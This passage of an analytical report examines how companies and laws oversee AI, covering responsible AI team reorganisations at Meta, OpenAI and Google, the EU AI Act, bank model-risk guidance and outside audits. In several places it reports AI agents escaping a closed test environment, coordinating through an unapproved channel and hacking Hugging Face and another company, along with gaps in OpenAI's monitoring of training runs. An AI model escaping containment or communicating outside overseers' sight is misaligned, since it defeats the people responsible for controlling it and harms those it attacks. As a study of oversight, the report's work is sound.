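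If a company bans AI altogether after such a failure, an employee who has found that a chatbot halves the time she spends on contracts has good reason to keep using it on her own phone. Her employer then has no log of her use, no agreement with the tool's supplier and no way to build in a warning. She also can't ask a colleague to check the answer without admitting where it came from. A ban that cut the number of users in a department from 100 to 40 would probably reduce the total number of mistakes, but the remaining ones would be harder to find. The Melbourne survey can't show how often bans have this effect, because it doesn't compare the same workplaces with and without a ban. A narrow ban makes more sense, for example on entering patients' records or generating legal citations, especially if employees have an approved tool for everything else.

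### Who acts on a warning

These controls work only if somebody sees them as part of their job. Smith, Luka and colleagues studied this in *Responsible Generative AI Use by Product Managers* (2025), using 25 interviews and a survey of about 300 people in product management. Product managers decide what goes into a product and when it is ready, so they are well placed to notice problems early. Many were unsure what responsible use required, had no clear incentive to find out, and assumed that another team was handling it. A responsible AI team can unintentionally encourage this assumption, because people may take its existence to mean that somebody else has checked.

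Product managers found it easier to put principles before short-term profit when senior managers clearly supported this. Without that support, some still took small steps that needed nobody's permission, such as checking outputs within their own team or keeping certain data out of a tool. These steps are worth encouraging, but they depend on the individual and may stop when that person changes jobs. The study relies on what product managers said about themselves.

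In a 2026 study, researchers interviewed 19 people who evaluate products built on language models, and found that these evaluators struggled to turn their results into changes. Suppose a test shows that the purchasing department's chatbot answers 82 per cent of contract questions correctly. The team could not tell from that figure whether to rewrite the chatbot's instructions, give it better copies of the contracts, switch to another model or stop using it for cancellation clauses. A list of the wrong answers, sorted by cause and with a person responsible for each cause, would be more useful than a more precise percentage.

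Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the Australian correspondence contains a small example. The official who reported the faulty links on 1 July had evidence that something was wrong with the footnotes, but she raised it with Deloitte as a formatting issue. Three days later, Deloitte delivered the final report with the invented books still in it.

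## Meta, OpenAI and Google: what changes when the team is moved or split

Whether anyone acts on a warning depends partly on which team the person giving it works in and who they report to. AI developers change both fairly often. Since 2023, Meta, OpenAI and Google have each moved or split a responsible AI team, and each has said the work would continue.

A company can keep such a promise and still weaken the team. Suppose it moves 50 specialists from a central office into its product groups. It still employs all of them, and they may see new models sooner than before. But each now reports to a manager with a launch date to meet, and nobody speaks for the whole group when a release looks dangerous. Reports that a company has "disbanded" a team rarely separate these effects, so it helps to look separately at staff numbers, access to models, reporting line and power to stop a release.

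### Meta's dispersal of its team

The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. Most members went to the group that builds generative AI products, and others joined the group that runs the company's AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Earlier that year, Microsoft had instead cut the last jobs on its ethics and society team.

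The move put specialists beside the engineers building Meta's chatbots. The evidence doesn't support blaming it for the rulebook that allowed those chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta still had a chief ethicist, who is listed among the people who approved the rules, and its child safety staff were still objecting to parts of the product in early 2024. Former members of the dissolved team may have argued against the rules from inside the product group, or helped to write them.

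### OpenAI: was the preparedness team disbanded?

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff more often. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, relays a report by the newsletter Platformer that the company disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved its members to other divisions. The team was named after OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. A separate internal group advises on releases, so closing the team probably did not change who could object to a launch.

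The reporting line changed next. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in July after two years in the post. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The change may have been smaller than it looked. Safety was already under Chen in the spring, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog's summary of reporting by The Information. If so, the July merger mainly put another manager between the safety staff and the chief executive.

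In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed ways to contain the danger. According to the newspaper, OpenAI handed each of the team's subjects to senior staff in existing teams, and described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes a more favourable explanation from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

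OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologises for repeating the story. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) kept its original article below the denial and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

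In both accounts, separate leaders handle hacking and biological risks, but the accounts differ on whether these leaders and their staff still form a team. OpenAI names Jain as their common superior, but she is also responsible for other safety work, and OpenAI mentions no new head of preparedness in its statement. If nobody holds that job, the Financial Times has a fair point, because no one below Jain is responsible for combining the findings on different dangers. But "disbanded" is misleading if the same people still run the same tests and discuss the results with each other. OpenAI could settle this by naming the person who now does what Scandinaro did.

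The arrangement may also predate the dispute. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an earlier head of preparedness, left the post in 2025 to become an intern elsewhere at OpenAI. The company already described the work as "distributed across multiple teams", according to the newsletter Obsolete.

Neither account shows that fewer people now do this work, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Company-wide totals for OpenAI are hard to compare. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, later said about 200 people worked on safety, according to Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. But Kolter's description included people who write rules for the models and teams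 that conduct investigations, so the group he described could grow even if Kokotajlo's narrower group shrank.

### Departures, and the power to stop work at OpenAI

Several people who had led OpenAI's safety and ethics work left within weeks of each other. Achiam resigned a few days before the news of Heidecke's departure, as Gizmodo noted, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Executives were leaving other parts of the company too, so these departures do not show that managers had overruled anyone. They can still weaken a team, because a successor has to find out which earlier objections proved right, and an interim head may hesitate to oppose a launch that the chief executive wants.

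After the reorganisation, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on the day of the denial. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold at publication. These measures followed the attack by its models on Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

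OpenAI also describes a new rule for alarms during training and testing. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, because the testers could not show that something was wrong. The new rule does not cover release decisions, however.

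The slowdown is weak evidence about the reorganisation. The Next Web notes that the company has not said who made the August decision. Former members of the preparedness team may have pressed for it from their new posts, or executives may have acted because the attack had drawn the attention of regulators and members of Congress. The attack happened before the reported break-up, so having a dedicated team did not prevent it. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover every training and testing run in which a model could use tools, and a different reporting line would not have let staff see the runs it missed.

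### Google: from Gebru's paper to global affairs

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, left after a dispute over a paper about large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned, among other things, that people would read meaning into fluent text that a model had assembled from patterns. Managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for doing so, including an explanation of how Google had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange to leave if they weren't met. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored relevant research, including work on reducing the problems it described.

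Gebru's paper, written two years before ChatGPT existed, described in general terms what happens when the purchasing employee believes a fluent, wrong answer about the supplier's contract. She was not objecting to the release of a particular product. Even if Dean's criticism was fair, Google lost someone whose job was to notice problems that had no test yet. Her colleagues could reasonably conclude that research critical of the company's technology might endanger their careers.

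The dispute over Bard, Google's first public rival to ChatGPT, was about whether to release it. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two reviewers had recommended blocking Bard's launch that March because they did not think it was ready. The newspaper's sources said Jen Gennai, the director of their group, removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks. Bloomberg reported the same month that she had overruled the evaluation, and that one employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar".

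Gennai said the reviewers' role did not include recommending against the launch. The objection therefore failed within the review group and did not reach the executives responsible for the product. Google says it released Bard as a limited experiment because of such internal debates, so the reviewers may have influenced the launch even though they did not stop it.

In April 2024, Google announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in its research division would join Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops its Gemini models, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined a central trust and safety team. Google said these changes would make it clearer who was accountable.

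In August 2026 Erin Woo of The Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google would make the opposite move, sending about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the wider reorganisation to early September.

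Some of the staff told managers that the move would make their research less independent. They also expected to learn less about what the Gemini developers were doing, which could prevent them from asking the right research questions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and that Google refused. The people who made these predictions did not want to move, but they know better than most outsiders how much they learn from working in the same laboratory as the developers.

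Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products. Google's reason for the 2024 move was closeness to the models, and its reason for the 2026 move was closeness to other responsibility teams. Both can be useful, but a team that moves closer to other responsibility teams may lose its closeness to the models.

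Staying in DeepMind would not have made the team fully independent either. In August Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory while remaining Google's chief AI architect, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The team would have reported, through its managers, to the person most responsible for building the models it tests.

The effect of the move depends largely on what happens to DeepMind's internal review. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a council that evaluates the laboratory's research and projects. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chaired it. The move may make little difference to what the 90 people catch if they still supply the council with evidence and can see unreleased models. If they have to request access each time, they are likely to find problems later than before.

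### What each reorganisation changed

| Reorganisation | Staff numbers | Access to models | Reporting line | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, November 2023 | Most members moved to other groups | Probably better for those in the product group | Managers of product and infrastructure groups | No known change |
| OpenAI's mission alignment team, February 2026 | Members reassigned | Not disclosed | Managers in several divisions | Probably unchanged |
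| OpenAI's preparedness work, summer 2026 | No reported job losses; the head changed posts | Probably as good as before | Subject leaders report to Jain, who was placed under Glaese in July | Unclear who makes the case against a release |
| Google, September 2026 | About 90 people moved; no reported cuts | Staff expect it to get worse | From DeepMind to global affairs | Not disclosed |

None of the companies is known to have made large staff cuts as part of these moves, so a promise to keep the same number of staff would not address the main criticisms. The reports contain the least information about the power to stop a release, which matters most once a team has found a problem.

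### The argument for placing specialists close to engineers

The first argument for keeping responsible AI teams close to product groups is timing. The specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed often heard about a product only after the company had trained the model and set a launch date. But early access doesn't depend on having a shared manager. A company can require product groups to invite reviewers from another division to the first design meeting, although it then has to enforce that rule when people are in a hurry.

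People who work beside engineers also learn things that nobody puts on a form, such as that a model passed a safety test only on the fourth attempt. The fears of Google's staff support this. But specialists can absorb a product group's assumptions along with its knowledge. This may be why Meta's chatbot rules seemed acceptable to the people who approved them, even though they appalled almost everyone else.

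Supporters of placing responsible AI staff within product teams also argue that engineers respond better to a colleague than to a memo. The Next Web similarly warns that a central team can become a place where concerns are filed and forgotten. This argument is convincing when the fix is easy, such as adding a confirmation screen. It is weaker when the fix is a three-month delay, because the colleague has the same deadline as the engineers and probably the same boss.

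Splitting specialists by subject can also make it harder to see how the parts of an incident are connected. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a closed test environment, shared what they had learned through an unapproved channel, and then hacked another company. An expert on hacking might concentrate on the break-in and an expert on model behaviour on the secret communication, so someone has to be responsible for connecting the two.

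### The argument for a separate reporting line

A separate reporting line is meant to deal with conflicts of interest, because a manager who has promised a launch tends to underrate a danger that will fall mainly on other people. One counterargument is that managers also suffer when a launch goes badly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after merging safety with research, so a combined organisation can hold a model back. But managers have much less reason to fear a harm that builds slowly, or that nobody will trace to the product, than one that makes headlines within days.

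Specialists can probably also argue more freely when the launch manager does not decide their pay, promotion and budget, but whoever does decide them has interests too. Google's global affairs division is not responsible for shipping Gemini, but it has to defend the company to legislators and may not welcome a study finding that the company's chatbot makes lonely people lonelier. Moving the team could therefore reduce the pressure to approve a model quickly but increase the pressure to keep quiet about test results.

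The argument also assumes that an objection will reach somebody who can stop the release. A separate reporting line does not guarantee this. Gennai led a review group, not the Bard product team, yet the Times reported that she removed the recommendation herself. A company would also need a rule that reviewers' recommendations go unedited to whoever decides on the release. The reviewers' director could attach a disagreement but not delete the original.

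Finally, reviewers in another division must know enough to raise good objections. This is the weakest premise, because reviewers who depend on the product group for information can be independent but badly informed. Guaranteed access to unreleased models, test results and engineers would solve most of this problem, but it would not fully replace the conversations people have when they work together.

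The arguments conflict less than they appear to, because working close to engineers mainly helps staff notice problems, while a separate reporting line mainly helps them win disagreements. A company can place specialists with the engineers and have someone outside the product group set their pay and hear their objections. This costs more, and the specialists may feel they belong to neither group, but it would keep the main benefit of each arrangement. Google's move looks less promising because it probably gives up some closeness, and a division concerned with public policy is a doubtful source of independence.

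### How to tell whether a move changed what a team catches

Counting the problems a team finds is not enough to tell whether moving it has made it less effective. Suppose that in the year before a move the team finds 40 serious problems before release, and users or outside researchers find another 10 afterwards. The team has caught 80 per cent of the known problems. In the year after the move it finds 45, and outsiders find 30. The company could truthfully say that the team was finding more problems, although the team's share had fallen to 60 per cent. That share could also fall for reasons other than the move, since a more capable model or more users would give outsiders more to find.

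In a fairer test, someone outside the team would give it versions of a model with known defects, such as misreading cancellation clauses in contracts, and count how many it catches before and after the move. The defects would have to be equally hard to find each time. The company would also have to repeat the test over several releases, because a fall from 16 out of 20 to 12 out of 20 could easily be chance.

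To learn whether managers listen to reviewers, a company would need to record every objection to a release, with the date, the evidence, the decision and who made it. Planted faults would not show this. If reviewers objected to ten launches a year before their team moved and two a year afterwards, the products might have become safer, or the reviewers might have lost access or stopped trying. Anonymous interviews with the reviewers could help distinguish these explanations.

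Neither OpenAI's denial nor Google's statement about its 90 staff includes such figures. OpenAI's system cards are somewhat more useful, because readers can compare models from before and after the summer of 2026. But the cards measure how the models behave, and a model can improve while its reviewers get worse at finding the remaining faults. To judge whether the reorganisation made a bad test result more or less likely to stop a release, outsiders would need to know how many such results staff reported before and after July, and what managers did about each one.

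## Laws that require competent overseers and outside audits

Meta, OpenAI and Google could largely decide where to place their responsible AI teams and how much power to give them. Lawmakers have begun to set requirements for the work, whichever department does it. The European Union will require companies to assign competent people to oversee certain AI systems, and some American states want outside audits of developers.

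### The EU AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. It distinguishes providers, who put an AI system on the market, from deployers, who use one in their work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It weakened the duty to train staff and postponed the date from which the main articles on human oversight apply, but did not change those articles.

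Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, sets out the training duty. It covers AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to make informed decisions about AI. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had enough of it. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what employees already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. Under the new text, companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

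The EU justified the change to the AI literacy duty by saying that strict obligations did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones. The BCG experiment, in which consultants did worse after training, is a better argument because it suggests that no employer could honestly guarantee that its staff will catch a model's mistakes. But a company can now probably meet the duty with a course that has no effect. The think tank interface points out that the change reduces companies' legal exposure without settling what AI literacy means in practice.

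Before the Omnibus, the European Commission, the EU's executive, warned that merely asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. Inside Privacy reports that employers also had to tell staff who used generative AI for translation or advertising copy about risks such as hallucination. Employers did not have to issue certificates, because internal records of the training would do.

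Articles 14 and 26 are more demanding, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
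- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

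Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists duties to monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it on them. A deployer must suspend use of a system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions.

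The duty to suspend could help overseers whose managers would otherwise overrule them, because a manager who keeps a system running after an overseer has documented a serious danger may be breaking the law. But Articles 14 and 26 concern systems in use, and neither gives a developer's staff the power to block a release.

### A ranking of job applicants and a question about a contract

The Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. Suppose an employer has a language model rank 500 applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top ten. The European Commission's *Employment* page includes a ranking tool of this kind among its examples. The Commission considers it high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions.

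According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission takes the same position in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), under which human involvement does not remove a system's high-risk status. This is sensible, since a company could otherwise avoid the oversight duties by paying someone to click "approve". However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

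The recruiter's power to override the ranking helps little unless she knows whom the model ranked too low. Reading the other 490 applications at three minutes each would take her about three working days, and the employer bought the tool to avoid that work. But she could read a random sample of 50 in two and a half hours. If the model had wrongly rejected 25 good candidates, she would have about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one. Article 26 does not define "necessary support", but the term ought to include time for a check like this.

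Reading contracts for a purchasing department is not on the high-risk list, however much a wrong answer costs. When the purchasing employee asks about the supplier's contract, the only one of these duties that applies is the duty to support her AI literacy.

| Duty | Model that ranks job applicants | Chatbot question about a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Applies now | Applies now |
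| Design the system for human oversight (Article 14) | From 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |
| Assign a competent overseer with authority (Article 26) | From 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Article 26) | From 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |
| Suspend a system that presents a risk (Article 26) | From 2 December 2027 | Does not apply |

Most everyday uses of language models resemble the contract question. The Commission normally excludes an assistant that answers new employees' questions about company policy, unless it affects their terms of work or helps to evaluate them. Tools that schedule interviews or organise CVs in a searchable database belong to the recruitment category but qualify for an exemption because they perform a narrow task.

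An employee can also turn a harmless tool into a high-risk one without realising it. A recruiter who pastes ten CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best three is using it much like the ranking tool. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose like this can become its provider, with a provider's heavier duties. The original developer must then share documentation and known failures, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers of general chatbots have an obvious reason to specify this. If the recruiter used her own phone, her employer may not know that it has any duties.

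The dates leave a further gap. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could buy a ranking tool in November 2027 and keep it outside these duties unless its design changed significantly. The size of this gap will depend largely on whether regulators count replacing the underlying language model as a significant change.

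### Effective challenge in American banks

Bank supervisors in the United States have an older and simpler account of what makes an overseer useful. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defined models broadly as quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as how many borrowers will default. It recommended "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. This depended on their competence, incentives and influence. Staff who validated a model should generally have no stake in whether it passed.

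This account explains several of the failures at AI developers. OpenAI's testers were competent enough to notice something wrong with the April 2025 update but lacked the influence to delay it. At Google, the reviewers who wanted to block Bard lost their influence when, according to the Times, their own director removed the recommendation. Meta's reviewers could presumably have refused to approve the chatbot rules but may have had little incentive to look for problems. By contrast, the lawyers who found the invented case in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion knew the law, wanted to win and could take the errors to a judge.

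Most of the BCG consultants had competence, incentives and influence, yet many still accepted GPT-4's wrong recommendation. These qualities may protect someone who has just read a persuasive answer less than they protect a reviewer who has not seen one.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but lists the necessary qualities as expertise, independence, and enough standing and influence to bring about change. The older wording was arguably better, because an independent reviewer may still have no particular reason to search hard for faults. The new guidance does mention misaligned incentives elsewhere, as a possible conflict of interest between a model's developers and its validators.

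The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's statistical model for scoring loan applications but not the chatbot in its purchasing department. The agencies still expect banks to work out suitable controls for such tools themselves. According to KPMG, the agencies also plan to ask for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

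The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

There is some reason to treat language models separately. A bank can compare its forecast of defaults with the actual number, but a chatbot answers thousands of unrelated questions, and nobody records how most of the answers turn out. Effective challenge is still possible without a forecast. For example, a bank could ask a contract lawyer from outside the purchasing department to test the chatbot on old contracts, reward her for finding errors, and let her restrict its use.

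### What an outside auditor could add

Illinois will require audits of large AI developers from 2028, and California adopted laws on AI auditors in 2026. The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord for the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company might still comply to avoid embarrassment, but it might stop if an audit threatened an important launch.

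Internal teams often have the best evidence about their company, but they usually cannot publish it or make anyone act on it. An auditor with full access could read every objection to a release and find out who rejected it and why. At Microsoft, an auditor could count how often the Sensitive Uses team asked for changes and how often product groups refused. At OpenAI, an auditor could count the cases in which reviewers wanted to call the police and managers decided against it. At Meta, an auditor could check dated versions of the chatbot rules to see whether the passages about children were there when the reviewers approved them. An auditor could also run the same test at several companies, which no company's own staff can do.

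The auditor needs a right to see this material and publish the main findings to be more useful than an internal team, and a regulator must be able to act on those findings. The Omnibus gives powers of this kind to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises some companies directly. The office can order a company to give access to its AI systems, explain them and preserve documents. It can also inspect premises and appoint independent auditors. When it decides a company has broken the rules, it must publish the company's name and any penalty.

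If a company makes promises during an investigation, the AI Office can also make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. OpenAI's promises after the April 2025 update were not binding in this way.

Audits also have limits. An auditor who only checked whether Meta's contractors followed the chatbot rules would have passed conversations that most parents would find appalling. A yearly audit would have come too late for OpenAI's April 2025 update, which the company withdrew within days, although an earlier audit might have revealed that the release process had no test for sycophancy. An audit requirement for large developers doesn't cover the companies that use their models, so nobody would audit how the purchasing department checks its chatbot's answers.

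A company that selects and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too critical, so states have good reason to regulate auditors as well as require audits. Deloitte, EY and KPMG, large accountancy firms that are obvious candidates for the work, have all had to correct or withdraw reports of their own that contained invented sources or false claims.

### Stronger teams or more paperwork?

Supporters of regulation argue that a legal duty gives a responsible AI team a stronger position inside the company. Deng and colleagues, drawing on their review of practitioner studies, want policymakers to use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build up their teams before a law applies. This works only if managers believe the deadline will hold. The Omnibus has postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems by more than a year, so a manager who hired staff early may feel that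 waiting would have been cheaper.

Banking has a longer record of outside oversight. Bank supervision is probably one reason finance companies already employed model risk officers, and having them helped the companies' review boards. But one of the finance boards that Hadley and colleagues studied judged its success by the absence of public failures, even though it could block a model, so a well-established board with the power to intervene can still have a poor idea of what it misses.

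Critics expect companies to respond to a new law by producing documents, and practitioners' experience supports them. Meta's former director of responsible innovation had seen self-assessments turn into box-checking. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers filed a motion containing an invented case even though the firm had carefully verified that they completed their training. Deng and colleagues themselves call for laws that put substantive accountability above procedural compliance. Human oversight can also give false reassurance. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," one speaker warned in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

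If a team of five spends two days a week on compliance documents, it loses 40 per cent of the time it could spend testing. Some documents are worth that time, because without a dated record of an objection, nobody can later establish whether managers overruled it or never heard it. A record is useful if it could reveal a failure, so a record that recruiters caught 12 of 20 planted errors is more useful than a certificate that every recruiter has completed a course.

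Laws seem to strengthen these teams most when staff already know about a problem but lack the power to deal with it. A legal duty to suspend a dangerous system, or an outside auditor who will read the file, makes their warnings harder to ignore. Laws help much less with problems nobody has noticed, because a company can give a competent overseer full authority and still have no test that reveals the fault.

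Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to high-risk systems, so there is no evidence of how they work in practice. From December 2027, regulators could ask employers how often their overseers reject a model's ranking of applicants. If overseers never reject one, the model may be excellent, or they may be approving whatever it produces. Testing them with a few deliberately wrong rankings would show which explanation is right.
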